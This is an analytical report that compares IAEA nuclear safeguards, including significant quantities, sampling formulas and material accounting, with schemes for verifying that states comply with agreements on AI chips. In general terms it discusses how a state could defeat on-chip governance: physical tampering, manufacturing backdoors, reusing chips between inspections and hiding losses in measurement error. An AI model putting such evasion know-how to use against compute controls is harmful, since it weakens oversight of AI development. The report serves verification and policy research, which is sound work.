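# IAEA detection and timeliness goals as a model for securing AI chips against states

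## What nuclear safeguards promise and why they are proposed for AI chips

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and runs checks, called safeguards, that states are not turning civil nuclear material into weapons. The state keeps its uranium and plutonium, while inspectors count and measure what it has declared, seal some of what they have checked, and return later to check that nothing is missing. Several writers on AI policy have proposed a similar arrangement for the specialised chips used to train and run large AI systems. A government that holds such chips can open, probe and alter them for as long as it likes, and the makers of current chips did not design them to withstand that. If a verifier could reliably detect such an attack soon after it began, the chips might not need to be unbreakable.

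### What a state agrees to

The duty to accept safeguards comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The model text is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Agreements based on it are called comprehensive safeguards agreements because they cover all nuclear material (essentially uranium, thorium and plutonium) in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control anywhere. This includes material the state has hidden, although most of the means of looking for it came later, with a supplementary agreement called the Additional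 Protocol.

The state does much of the work. It runs a national accounting system that records what each site receives, produces, ships and loses. It also takes physical inventories and reports them, gives the IAEA design information about its plants, and lets inspectors in. The IAEA then checks the state's figures against its own measurements. The model agreement also limits the IAEA. Inspectors may ask only for the minimum information they need, must protect commercial secrets, and must examine especially sensitive designs on the state's premises if the state prefers. A state can object to a particular inspector. It can also take material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as submarine propulsion, if it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA.

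The IAEA's Board of Governors may act when it finds that the agency "is not able to verify" that no material has been diverted, meaning removed from its permitted use. The Board does not have to prove that a diversion occurred.

The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards, though each has volunteered some civil facilities for inspection. This makes safeguards an awkward model for AI, because the bilateral agreements people most often imagine are between the United States and China, and comprehensive safeguards have never applied to either.

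### The objective in paragraph 28

Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153 defines the objective of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and deterrence of such diversion "by the risk of early detection". An article in the IAEA *Bulletin* calls the phrase about unknown purposes very important in practice, because it means the IAEA does not have to find out what became of diverted material. If an agreement on AI chips used the same wording, its verifier could raise an alarm over 5,000 missing accelerators without knowing what anyone had computed on them.

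The IAEA quantifies its safeguards goal with an amount of material, a probability and a time. The amount is the significant quantity, which is roughly how much nuclear material it takes before the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. The detection probability is the chance that inspection reveals a diversion of a given size. The time depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal weapon components, because a later warning is of little use. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) combines the three in a performance target for inspectors, which is a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a set period.

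Safeguards offer "credible assurances" because, according to the glossary, absolute assurance is impossible. The glossary also calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", though deterrence is expected to grow with the ability to detect. Of the two aims in paragraph 28, detection and deterrence, only detection is therefore quantified. Detection has mostly been applied to states with no wish to cheat. An explanatory IAEA booklet compares the agency to an auditor whose findings dispel distrust, and says deterrence matters in very few cases, if any. A long run of clean audits in such states is weak evidence of how well the system would work against a determined government.

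Another article in the IAEA *Bulletin* reports an older complaint that talk of timely detection and deterrence had pushed the state's basic undertaking, in paragraph 1, into the background. The complaint was fair, and it applies more strongly to chips, because nuclear inspectors verify a promise that nearly every state has made, while no treaty yet contains a comparable promise about computing power.

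Safeguards also differ from physical protection, with which they are often confused. Physical protection means guards, fences and locks against thieves and saboteurs, and the state normally supplies it. Safeguards monitor the state itself, which employs the guards and keeps the records. The glossary lists concealment methods a state could use, such as falsifying records, borrowing material from another site during an inspection, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, or keeping inspectors out of the room. The two also differ in timing. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues that the concept of timely warning used for states does not apply directly to terrorist groups.

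Export controls determine who may receive an item. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the American controls on AI chips assume someone can verify the end user after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. Safeguards start at about the point where export controls stop, when the party that might misuse the item already has it.

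### The rules a chip might carry, and the state that holds it

A governed AI accelerator is a data-centre AI chip, such as NVIDIA's H100, whose location or use is subject to rules that its holder may want to break. One rule concerns where the chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Another rule requires the chip to renew a licence periodically, or it slows down or stops. A third would cap the training of large models, using a counter on the chip that adds up its arithmetic operations and halts the chip at a threshold. Ansari rates software-based location checks as near-term engineering, but says on-chip counters and hardware licences still need research and development.

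Limits on training are the most ambitious of these rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, a draft treaty, would forbid large-scale training but let existing AI services run, so someone would have to verify what the chips are doing. If the treaty's technical body could not be sufficiently sure of this, the holder would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

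A nuclear inspector can measure how far a sample of uranium has been enriched, but according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project (2025)*, an inspector in a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from prohibited computation. Inspectors would therefore have to rely largely on records that the chips keep or on locks inside them, which are useful only if nobody has altered the chips.

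Ansari sorts attackers into commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and nation-states. Firms mostly attack firmware and licence logic, which existing techniques such as signed firmware can in principle protect. A state has semiconductor laboratories, so it can strip the packaging from a chip, probe its circuits with microscopic needles and rewire them with a focused ion beam. It can also destroy as many chips as it needs to while it learns how. The H100's existing protections don't address these attacks, because NVIDIA designed them to isolate cloud customers from one another, not to defend the chip from its owner.

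*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes circuits that stop a chip from running without a valid licence, with the aim of preventing the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The main opponent it considers is a clandestine non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion. It treats a state openly unlocking chips in its possession as a more ambitious threat model. A billion dollars is $100,000 a chip if spread over 10,000 chips, but $10,000 a chip if spread over 100,000. The cost of breaking each chip therefore depends a good deal on how many the attacker holds, at least for attacks in which most of the money goes on finding the method.

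Ansari replies that physical attacks do not scale, because editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible even for a very capable actor. That seems right for circuit editing, but less obviously right for a flaw or secret key that an attacker finds once and can reuse on every chip of the same design. Whether an attack is economically plausible also depends on what the chips are worth to the attacker. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, warns that states might come to see defection from an AI agreement as highly valuable, so verification would have to withstand major efforts to hide violations. A government that cannot buy more accelerators, because of export controls or a treaty, has no reason to cap its spending on unlocking the ones it has at their market price.

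### Resisting tampering and revealing it

A tamper-resistant device, such as a steel door, is hard to alter. A tamper-evident device is hard to alter without leaving a trace. A numbered seal on a cupboard is tamper-evident, even though anyone with pliers can get past it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development (2025)* adds that the evidence should be easy for an inspector to notice and hard for an attacker to hide.

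For commercial and non-state attackers, Ansari wants enough resistance to make cheating more expensive than compliance. For states, the standard is "tamper-evident assurance", modeled on the IAEA's approach: if a government attacks its own chips, the attack should leave evidence that inspections, cutting open sample chips, or inconsistencies in a chip registry can reveal. This report tests that proposal, which judges security by how likely and how quickly someone would notice a breach large enough to matter, rather than by the cost of breaking one chip.

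Ansari does not attach an amount, a probability or a deadline to this standard, and asks only that the evidence can be found later. That would not meet paragraph 28's requirement of timely detection. The standard also does little against what Ansari thinks is the more serious threat from states, a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacture that spreads through a whole production run. Nobody has to open a chip that leaves the factory with a backdoor, so the chip shows no sign of having been opened.

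Other writers would prefer prevention to detection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that on-site inspections can only be so thorough and that features that prevent tampering would be better. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* argues that AI capabilities may jump unpredictably, so verification should follow computations in real time and ideally block violations. If preventive features this effective existed, the case for borrowing from the IAEA would be much weaker. Even without them, making chips harder to break helps detection, because a slower attack gives inspectors longer to find it.

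### From arms control to a list of tools

Baker's study draws lessons for AI chips from three kinds of nuclear treaty: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, arms limits between Washington and Moscow, and bans on nuclear tests. It assumes that states must be able to catch violators quickly and reliably. For each kind of treaty, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure, though weaker predecessors did, and the early IAEA system repeatedly missed secret facilities. Baker concludes that "with certain preparations" the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on AI chips would be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control has already managed. These preparations are substantial and include secure ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' secrets.

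An appendix to the study sketches how inspections could work, building on an earlier scheme by Yonadav Shavit. Inspectors name a random sample of chip identifiers, the operator presents those chips, and the inspectors check that none is missing or altered. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against the use of chips at secret sites and three against tampering at known ones. The sketch assumes, however, that an inspector can recognise an altered chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* makes the same assumption when it calls the check easy "if we have good tamper-evident chips to begin with".

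Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, surveyed ten methods, from satellite images and whistleblowers to data-centre inspections and on-chip location tracking, and gave an evasion technique for each. They want warnings that are "early", meaning before the violator gains any meaningful unauthorised advantage, and "reliable", meaning that detection is very likely. These criteria correspond to the IAEA's goals for timeliness and detection probability, but they still lack figures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and calls IAEA verification a vital role model, citing the exposure of undeclared activities in Iran and of discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. Baker's account is more balanced because it also covers what the IAEA missed.

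*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) is the most methodical comparison so far. It examines the agency's individual working methods and leaves aside whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". Krawec lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme, grouped by whether the information comes from the state, the inspectors, or other sources such as news reports and tips from other governments. For each tool, she looks for a counterpart in the oversight of AI models and of computing power. She then judges feasibility by technical difficulty, the need for cooperation between countries, the willingness of those who would have to act, and whether the tool could be in place within about a year.

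She uses three tools as worked examples. An open-source database gets a high rating because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. It would be modelled on one in which IAEA analysts collect and tag news, papers and company announcements. Voluntary reporting by AI developers gets a medium rating because companies already publish documents about their models' capabilities and risks, but how much they add depends on their goodwill. Hardware inventories, in which data centres would confidentially submit itemised lists of their chips and other equipment, get a low rating because no central body has the power to demand them.

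These are one analyst's judgements of how easily each tool could come into use. The order might well be reversed if the tools were ranked by how well they would catch a cheating government. A state that hides chips will not report them voluntarily, and it will try to keep them out of the news. INFCIRC/153 treats accountancy as "of fundamental importance", with seals and cameras as complements, and accountancy starts from an inventory. Krawec's low rating reflects a missing institution more than a technical obstacle, since data-centre operators can presumably list their own equipment. But until someone can require that list, inspectors will not know how many accelerators should be in a given hall.

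## How much is a significant quantity, of plutonium and of computing power

Even with an inventory in hand, inspectors need to decide how large a shortfall to look for, because hunting for a single missing gram or a single missing chip would cost far more than hunting for enough to matter. For nuclear material the significant quantity (SQ) settles this, and the IAEA lists these values in its glossary:

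| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| High-enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. The first three rows list "direct use" materials, which a state could put into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor. The other materials need one of those steps first, so the IAEA sets a larger SQ for them.

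The amount of uranium that counts as one SQ changes abruptly at 20% enrichment. At 20%, one SQ is 125 kg of uranium, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235. Just below 20%, it is about 375 kg. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, calculated that enriching those 375 kg further would yield about 80 kg of weapons-grade uranium, or three SQs of high-enriched uranium. A state with an enrichment plant can therefore turn one SQ into three.

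For each plant, the IAEA's inspection goal includes being able to conclude that nobody diverted one SQ or more between two stocktakings.

### Why it is not a critical mass

A critical mass is the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction for a given shape, density and surroundings. It falls sharply as enrichment rises. Arms Control Wonk (2012), an arms control blog, gives about 400 kg for uranium enriched to 20%, surrounded by 5 cm of beryllium to reflect neutrons, and 28 kg for uranium enriched to 90%. An SQ of the 20% material is less than a third of its critical mass. Nobody could make a bomb from that amount without enriching it further, which a state could do.

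For weapons-grade material, the relation is reversed. The IAEA explained in a booklet from the early 1980s that its SQs exceed the minimum critical mass because they include metal lost in casting and machining. A weapon also compresses its core, and denser metal needs less mass to go critical. The SQ does not adjust for compression. It is a round number for each class of material, which inspectors can apply without knowing the weapon design a state has in mind.

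### Where the numbers came from

The figures of 8 kg and 25 kg come from a 1967 United Nations report that estimated the cost of nuclear warheads of about 20 kilotons, roughly the yield of the Nagasaki bomb. Ten years later, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of experts who advise the IAEA, recommended them as provisional planning guidelines for inspectors. The agency accepted them as provisional.

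The IAEA wrote in the booklet that parameters such as the significant quantity "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and that policy has to enter into the choice. The loss of one significant quantity might have serious political repercussions in one country without nuclear weapons and far fewer in another. The values concern a country's first bomb, and the same loss would have hardly any military significance in a state that already has an arsenal.

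Inspectors do not always set out to detect the loss of exactly one SQ. At a research reactor they count fuel assemblies and expect to notice if one is missing, even though an assembly normally holds no more than 400 grams of high-enriched uranium, far less than one SQ. At plants that handle powders and liquids, measurement errors of around 1% of the material can add up to more than an SQ. When the booklet appeared, the IAEA had set goals of up to five SQs at a few plants making low-enriched fuel. NTI's *The IAEA’s Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Verification Mechanism* (2020) reports that accountancy alone could not have revealed the loss of one SQ over a year at large reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, so groups of states had to work out additional measures with the agency.

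### The case that the values are too high

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, asked the IAEA in August 1994 to cut its significant quantities for direct-use materials about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium or uranium-233 and 3 kg of uranium-235. Cochran and Paine (1995) set out the reasoning in *Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons*. The Nagasaki bomb used 6.1 kg of plutonium and yielded 20 kilotons. Cochran and Paine estimated that the same design with a 3 kg core would still have yielded about 1 kiloton, enough to wreck some 40 city blocks. In 1951 the United States tested devices with about 1 to 2 kg of plutonium and 5 to 6 kg of high-enriched uranium, each of which yielded about a kiloton.

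They estimated the plutonium needed for three levels of skill:

| Yield | Low skill | Medium skill | High skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3 kg | 1.5 kg | 1 kg |
| 10 kilotons | 5 kg | 3 kg | 2 kg |
| 20 kilotons | 6 kg | 3.5 kg | 3 kg |

None of these entries reaches 8 kg. In their view, the allowance for manufacturing losses does not justify the official value, since a bomb-maker can recover much of what is lost. They also argued that an SQ should be well below the minimum for a weapon, because a state can take a little from each of several sites. The IAEA's booklet had judged that strategy unattractive because many plants and their staff would have to cooperate.

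To show how the size of the SQ affects inspections, Cochran and Paine described a plant that handles 700 kg of plutonium a year, of which 15 kg a year sticks in the machinery. The operator can measure that residue only to within 10%, so the uncertainty reaches 7.5 kg after five years. Inspectors using an 8 kg SQ would have reason to worry only at about that point. With an SQ of 1 kg, they would ask the operator within the first year to shut down and clean out the equipment.

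An IAEA spokesman, David Kyd, conceded at the time that the agency had known for a while that its estimates were too high, but said its member states set the benchmarks. He thought lower values could easily double the $68 million a year the agency was then spending on inspections. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the American government, wanted the plutonium figure lowered to 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had run weapons design at Los Alamos, vehemently disagreed with the proposal, arguing that terrorist groups might not be able to match expert designers. That is reasonable for terrorists, but safeguards are aimed at governments, which can hire good designers and give them years to work.

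Bruno Pellaud, then head of the agency's safeguards department, gave its formal answer. He wrote that repeated reviews had taken into account the physics, the spread of weapons knowledge and the cost of inspection, and had not found enough reason to change the values. He added that detection is a continuum, with some chance of catching a diversion of any size, so 8 kg is not a special threshold. On this view, the SQ is a unit for planning inspections, and a loss of 7 kg is no more acceptable than a loss of 9 kg.

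It is a fair description of how inspections work, but it doesn't answer the objection. Suppose inspectors check a random sample that has a 90% chance of exposing the removal of 8 kg, spread over equal items. The same sample has roughly a 68% chance of exposing the removal of 4 kg, and about 25% for 1 kg. If a competent state needs only 4 kg, its risk of detection is about 68%, rather than the official 90%, which assumes it takes twice as much as it needs.

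The IAEA has not changed these values. Cochran was still calling them "technically erroneous and excessive" in 2005, and the agency's 2022 glossary repeats them. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. He estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted the same figure, which makes any change politically contentious because the agency is chronically short of money.

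### A significant quantity of chips

Carried over to AI, the definition would read something like this: the approximate number of accelerators for which the possibility of training a model of a given capability, within a given time, cannot be excluded. The number follows from a simple division:

chips = H / (a × u × T)

H is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The speed a is a chip's peak number of operations per second, and the utilisation u is the fraction of that peak it achieves in practice. Utilisation is well below one because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. T is the length of the run in seconds.

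President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the American government. Completing a run of that size in 90 days would take about 32,150 NVIDIA H100s or their equivalent. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, or 4 × 10^14 at 40% utilisation. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, one chip therefore performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations.

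This estimate is less exact than it looks. "Cannot be excluded" is a cautious standard, and a verifier applying it would have to assume that the cheating state is capable and patient. If the state trains at lower numerical precision, which doubles the H100's peak speed, reaches 50% utilisation and takes 180 days, the figure drops to about 6,430, a fifth of the first estimate, for the same chip and training run. The dispute over plutonium was about a factor of eight and had a similar cause, disagreement over how much skill to assume the cheater has.

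The nuclear definition does not include time. How long a state has kept eight kilograms of plutonium doesn't affect whether it is enough for a bomb, whereas a state with fewer chips can make up for it by running them for longer. The training run in this case needs about 2.9 million chip-days. A thousand H100s would take almost eight years to supply that many, by which time the resulting model would presumably be of little interest, but 8,000 would take only about a year. A threshold in chips therefore means little unless the agreement also specifies how long a hidden cluster might run before someone finds it.

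### A number that shrinks

H is the larger difficulty because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation, through better model designs, training methods and data. If the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, the 32,150 chips of the worked example become about 10,700 after one year, 3,570 after two, and 130 after five, which would fit in a small room.

Threefold is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year. The uncertainty range for the halving time is five to fourteen months. After two years, the threshold would be about 9,800 chips if the halving time were fourteen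 months and about 1,150 if it were five.

The rate may also depend on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the earlier work implied for the whole period. Their experiments on small models and other published results explained a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest seemed to come from improvements that help more as training runs get larger, above all the switch from older recurrent networks to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If that is right, a small hidden cluster gains less from new algorithms than a leading laboratory does, and the estimated drop to 130 chips is too pessimistic. However, both studies measure how well models predict text, so they miss the gains from further training a finished model to reason or use tools.

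No verifier could work with a fixed number under these conditions, and the IAEA's record on changing one is discouraging. It has kept the same plutonium value since 1977, although its own spokesman admitted it was too high, because the states that would have to approve a lower value would also have to pay for the extra inspections. States in a compute agreement would face the same decision every year. Moore's rule of thumb is that halving the significant quantity doubles the inspections, so if the threshold fell to a third of its value each year, the work would triple each year even if nobody built another data centre. An agreement could include a schedule for lowering the threshold, so that states had to vote to stop the decline rather than to approve each reduction. Somebody would still have to measure the real rate, using research that companies increasingly keep private.

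### Where the comparison strains

A nuclear explosion requires a minimum amount of plutonium, though designers have managed to reduce it. There is no comparable physical minimum at 10^26 operations. A training run half that size produces a somewhat weaker model, and officials chose the figure because they needed a threshold. The IAEA also admits that its numbers are partly a policy choice, so the difference is smaller than it first appears. But the agency could start with a device that everyone agreed was dangerous and ask how much plutonium it contained. For AI, governments would first have to agree on which capability they fear, and then on how much computation it takes, which they may not be able to determine reliably until somebody has trained the model.

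Improvements in chips are easier to handle, because computing power can be counted in H100-equivalents. Using chips two and a half times as fast as an H100 cuts the example to 12,860 chips, but the total is still 32,150 H100-equivalents. Nuclear inspectors use a similar unit, the effective kilogram, which for enriched uranium is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. Arms Control Wonk applied it to Iran's stock in 2012, when 100 kg at 20% came to 4 effective kilograms. Measured by its uranium-235 content, the same stock was 20 kg, or 80% of an SQ. The choice of unit can therefore decide whether a stockpile looks alarming. Chips can also be measured in many ways, and peak arithmetic speed ignores memory and the links between chips, which can matter as much for some kinds of work.

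Reuse is a more serious problem, because chips survive a training run. A state that builds a bomb with 8 kg of plutonium can't return the plutonium without giving up the bomb. A group of 32,150 chips could complete four such runs in a year, or finish one and return to its declared work before the inspectors' next visit, with every serial number in place and the trained model stored on a few disks elsewhere. Periodic chip counts would not reveal the training, so inspectors would need evidence of what the chips did between visits.

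The formula also covers only the training of new models from scratch, but a state may get what it wants by running a model it already has or training it further. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 modified to meet American export rules, for about two months. Turning V3 into R1-Zero, a model much better at mathematics and programming, took only 512 H800s for about 200 hours, less than 4% of the chip-hours used to train V3. Under an agreement that monitored only for training runs of V3's size, this second step would have gone unnoticed.

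Running a model requires no minimum amount of computing power. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each word fragment needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce one. If an H100 runs at 10% of its peak speed, it produces about 500 fragments a second, and 1,000 chips produce half a million a second. Whether 1,000 chips are a significant quantity depends on what the model can do. They could run only a modest chatbot service, but if the model could find and exploit software flaws unaided, they could do the work of a large staff of hackers. An agreement that covered use as well as training would therefore need at least two numbers, and the one for use would fall whenever someone released or stole a better model.

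What counts as a significant quantity also depends on who is being inspected. The nuclear values concern a country's first bomb. The United States and China already train advanced models openly, so the importance of a hidden stock of 10,000 chips would depend mainly on what the other side has and what the agreement allows. The stock might be decisive if both had agreed to stop large-scale training, but without such a limit it would matter little, much like an extra 8 kg of plutonium in a country with thousands of warheads.

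Chips are easier to account for than bulk plutonium. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors don't have to allow for a 1% error in the total. They can aim to notice a single missing accelerator, as they already do with a single fuel assembly. The SQ then matters chiefly because it determines how many chips they have to examine for alterations, which is the expensive part of the job.

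### Thresholds that people have proposed

Governments and researchers have already specified numbers of chips for various purposes, though they do not call them significant quantities. The strictest limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a likely cause of human extinction. Its 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (two ordinary eight-chip servers) into monitored facilities.

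At the other end, the 2023 executive order asked for reports on any single cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A Commerce Department rule of the same month, which the new administration withdrew in May before it took full effect, would have let most countries import about 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years, and let individual buyers obtain up to about 1,700 a year without a licence. The proposal for embedded off-switches, with its figure of 10,000 chips, falls between these. The formula puts them on one scale:

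| Threshold | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty, monitored clusters | 16 | 5 × 10^22 |
| 2025 US export rule, sales without a licence | 1,700 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Embedded off-switches | 10,000 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 2025 US export rule, national cap | 50,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 2023 US executive order, reported clusters | 100,000 | 3 × 10^26 |

The highest threshold is more than 6,000 times the lowest. Some of this gap reflects different aims, since a ban has to cover small clusters that a reporting rule for companies can ignore. Much of it reflects disagreement about how much computing power is dangerous. The 2,048 chips DeepSeek used to train V3, one of the best openly available models when it came out, would have fallen below all but the first two thresholds.

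MIRI's monitoring threshold of 16 chips looks less extreme beside the other limits in its draft treaty, which would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a 90-day run at the first limit needs about 320 chips, 20 times the threshold, and one at the second needs 32, twice the threshold. Sixteen chips would take about five years to reach the first limit and six months to reach the second. Cochran and Paine wanted the same kind of unit for plutonium, one set far enough below the dangerous amount that a state cannot assemble that amount from pieces too small to count. A much higher chip threshold would make that hard to prevent, because a state can link chips in different buildings. A hundred unmonitored clusters of 300 chips would come close to the 32,150 needed for a run of 10^26 operations.

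The draft also addresses the shrinking threshold by restricting research into more efficient training algorithms. If that worked, H would stay roughly constant and 16 chips could remain the right number for years. But the restriction would be harder to verify than the chips, because a few people with a small cluster can do the research. A state that secretly broke the restriction would know that its own significant quantity had fallen, while inspectors would still be using the old figure.

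## Detection probability and how many items inspectors must check

Whatever figure they use for a significant quantity (SQ), inspectors rarely have time to examine everything a state has declared, so they examine a random sample large enough that a diversion of one SQ would probably show up in it. If inspectors can recognise a tampered chip when they examine it, the simple calculation used for nuclear material also works for chips, and the samples are surprisingly small. Finding out what an intact chip has been computing requires bookkeeping, where the nuclear experience is less encouraging.

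### The sample-size formula

Suppose a store holds N identical cans of plutonium, and the state has secretly emptied D of them and refilled them with something harmless. Inspectors pick n cans at random. An emptied can stays out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so all D stay out with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. Inspectors set this equal to β, the risk of failure they are willing to accept, and solve for n:

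n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

Inspectors round the result up to a whole number. The IAEA glossary gives this as the basic formula for any group of similar items. D is the goal amount, here one SQ, divided by the average content of an item and rounded up, so it is the smallest number of items a state could empty to obtain that amount. The formula is slightly approximate because inspectors don't check the same item twice, so each pick changes the odds for the next.

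Take 500 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. One SQ is 8 kg, so D is 4. The IAEA commonly works at three verification levels:

| Verification level | β | Cans to check, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| High (90%) | 0.1 | 219 |
| Medium (50%) | 0.5 | 80 |
| Low (20%) | 0.8 | 28 |

Raising the detection probability from 50% to 90% nearly triples the number of items inspectors must check. If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding an empty can on each visit, they have a 67% chance of finding at least one over five visits, provided they draw a fresh random sample each time and the cans are still empty.

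The fraction of items that inspectors must check depends on β and D, and hardly at all on the size of the store. A store with ten times as many cans would need ten times as many checks, because the state would still have to empty only four cans. Sampling works best when the state has to interfere with many items. If the original tonne of plutonium came in 100,000 pieces of 10 grams, the state would have to take 800 pieces, and inspectors would need to check only 288.

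A state might interfere with more cans than it has to and take less from each. If it removes 500 grams from each of 16 cans, a sample of 68 has a 90% chance of including one of them. If it removes 40 grams from each of 200 cans, a sample of six is enough, but an inspector then has to notice that a can is 2% short. The IAEA classes a defect as gross, partial or bias depending on whether most, some or only a little of the material is missing. It divides the sample accordingly, so that inspectors check many cans quickly with crude instruments and a few slowly with precise ones.

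### Recognising a falsified can

The formula gives only the chance of picking at least one falsified can, which the IAEA calls the selection probability. Inspectors must also recognise the can as falsified when they examine it, and the chance of that is the identification probability. The detection probability combines the two. If the identification probability is q, inspectors miss all D falsified cans with a probability of about (1 − qn/N)^D.

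With q at 50%, the 219 checks in the example give a detection probability of 63% instead of 90%. Inspectors would have to check 438 cans to get back to 90%. With q at 40%, even checking all 500 would give only 87%. According to the glossary, a verification level of 90% does not guarantee a 90% chance of detection.

Inspectors can catch more falsified cans by flagging smaller apparent shortfalls, but they will then also accuse more honest operators. Suppose their measurement of a 2 kg can has a standard error of 20 grams, and the state has taken 40 grams from each falsified can. If they flag only cans that appear at least 47 grams short, they catch 37% of the falsified cans and wrongly flag 1% of the full ones. Lowering the threshold to 20 grams raises those rates to 84% and 16%. To improve both rates at once, inspectors need a more precise measurement.

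The false alarm probability is the chance that a test signals a loss when nobody has diverted anything. The IAEA generally sets it at a small value such as 1%, to limit how many discrepancies it has to investigate. Even 1% is too high if it applies to each can separately. Checking 219 cans in a store where nothing is wrong would produce about two false alarms on average, and at least one in 89% of inspections. Inspectors therefore need a lower false alarm probability for each can, or a way to measure again before they report anything. If a can still looks wrong, they draw a follow-up sample.

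### Losses that hide in measurement error

In a reprocessing plant, plutonium flows through pipes and tanks dissolved in acid, so inspectors can't count items and must calculate a balance instead. They add what the plant received to its opening stock, then subtract what it shipped and what remains. The difference is called "material unaccounted for", or MUF. It is almost never zero, even when no plutonium has been diverted, so inspectors must judge whether measurement error could explain it.

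If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, and measures it with a standard error of 1%, that error is 80 kg, or 10 SQ. To keep the false alarm probability at 1%, inspectors could treat the MUF as suspicious only if it exceeded about 186 kg. A state that took 8 kg would have a 1.3% chance of setting off the alarm, compared with 1% for a state that took nothing. It would have to take about 290 kg, or 36 SQ, for the chance of detection to reach 90%. To detect the loss of 8 kg with the same probability, the plant would need to reduce its standard error to about 2.2 kg, or 0.03% of the plutonium it handles.

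Taking more measurements reduces only random errors. If the plant processed its 8 tonnes in 100 batches, and each measurement had its own random 1% error, the errors would mostly cancel out, leaving a standard error of about 8 kg in the total. But if the same badly calibrated instrument made every measurement wrong by 1% in the same direction, the total would be off by the full 80 kg. The IAEA calls this a systematic error.

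Japan's Tokai plant, which was much smaller than Rokkasho, shows how such errors build up. In 2003, after about 25 years of operation, the Japanese government acknowledged that the plant's operators had measured 206 kg less plutonium than should have come out of it. The government later attributed most of the gap to radioactive decay, plutonium left in waste, and overestimates of what the fuel had contained, but 59 kg, more than seven SQ, remained unexplained. Nobody found evidence of diversion, but the accounts alone could not have ruled it out.

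An operator can exploit the uncertainty without falsifying anything, by removing material, letting the books show the loss, and attributing it to measurement error. The glossary calls this diversion into MUF. It also describes "MUF tuners", entries such as waste and discards that an operator can exaggerate to bring the MUF to a convenient value if nobody checks them. Alternatively, the operator can leave the books unchanged, so that they overstate what is in the containers, which inspectors can discover only by measuring the containers.

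### Ten million chips

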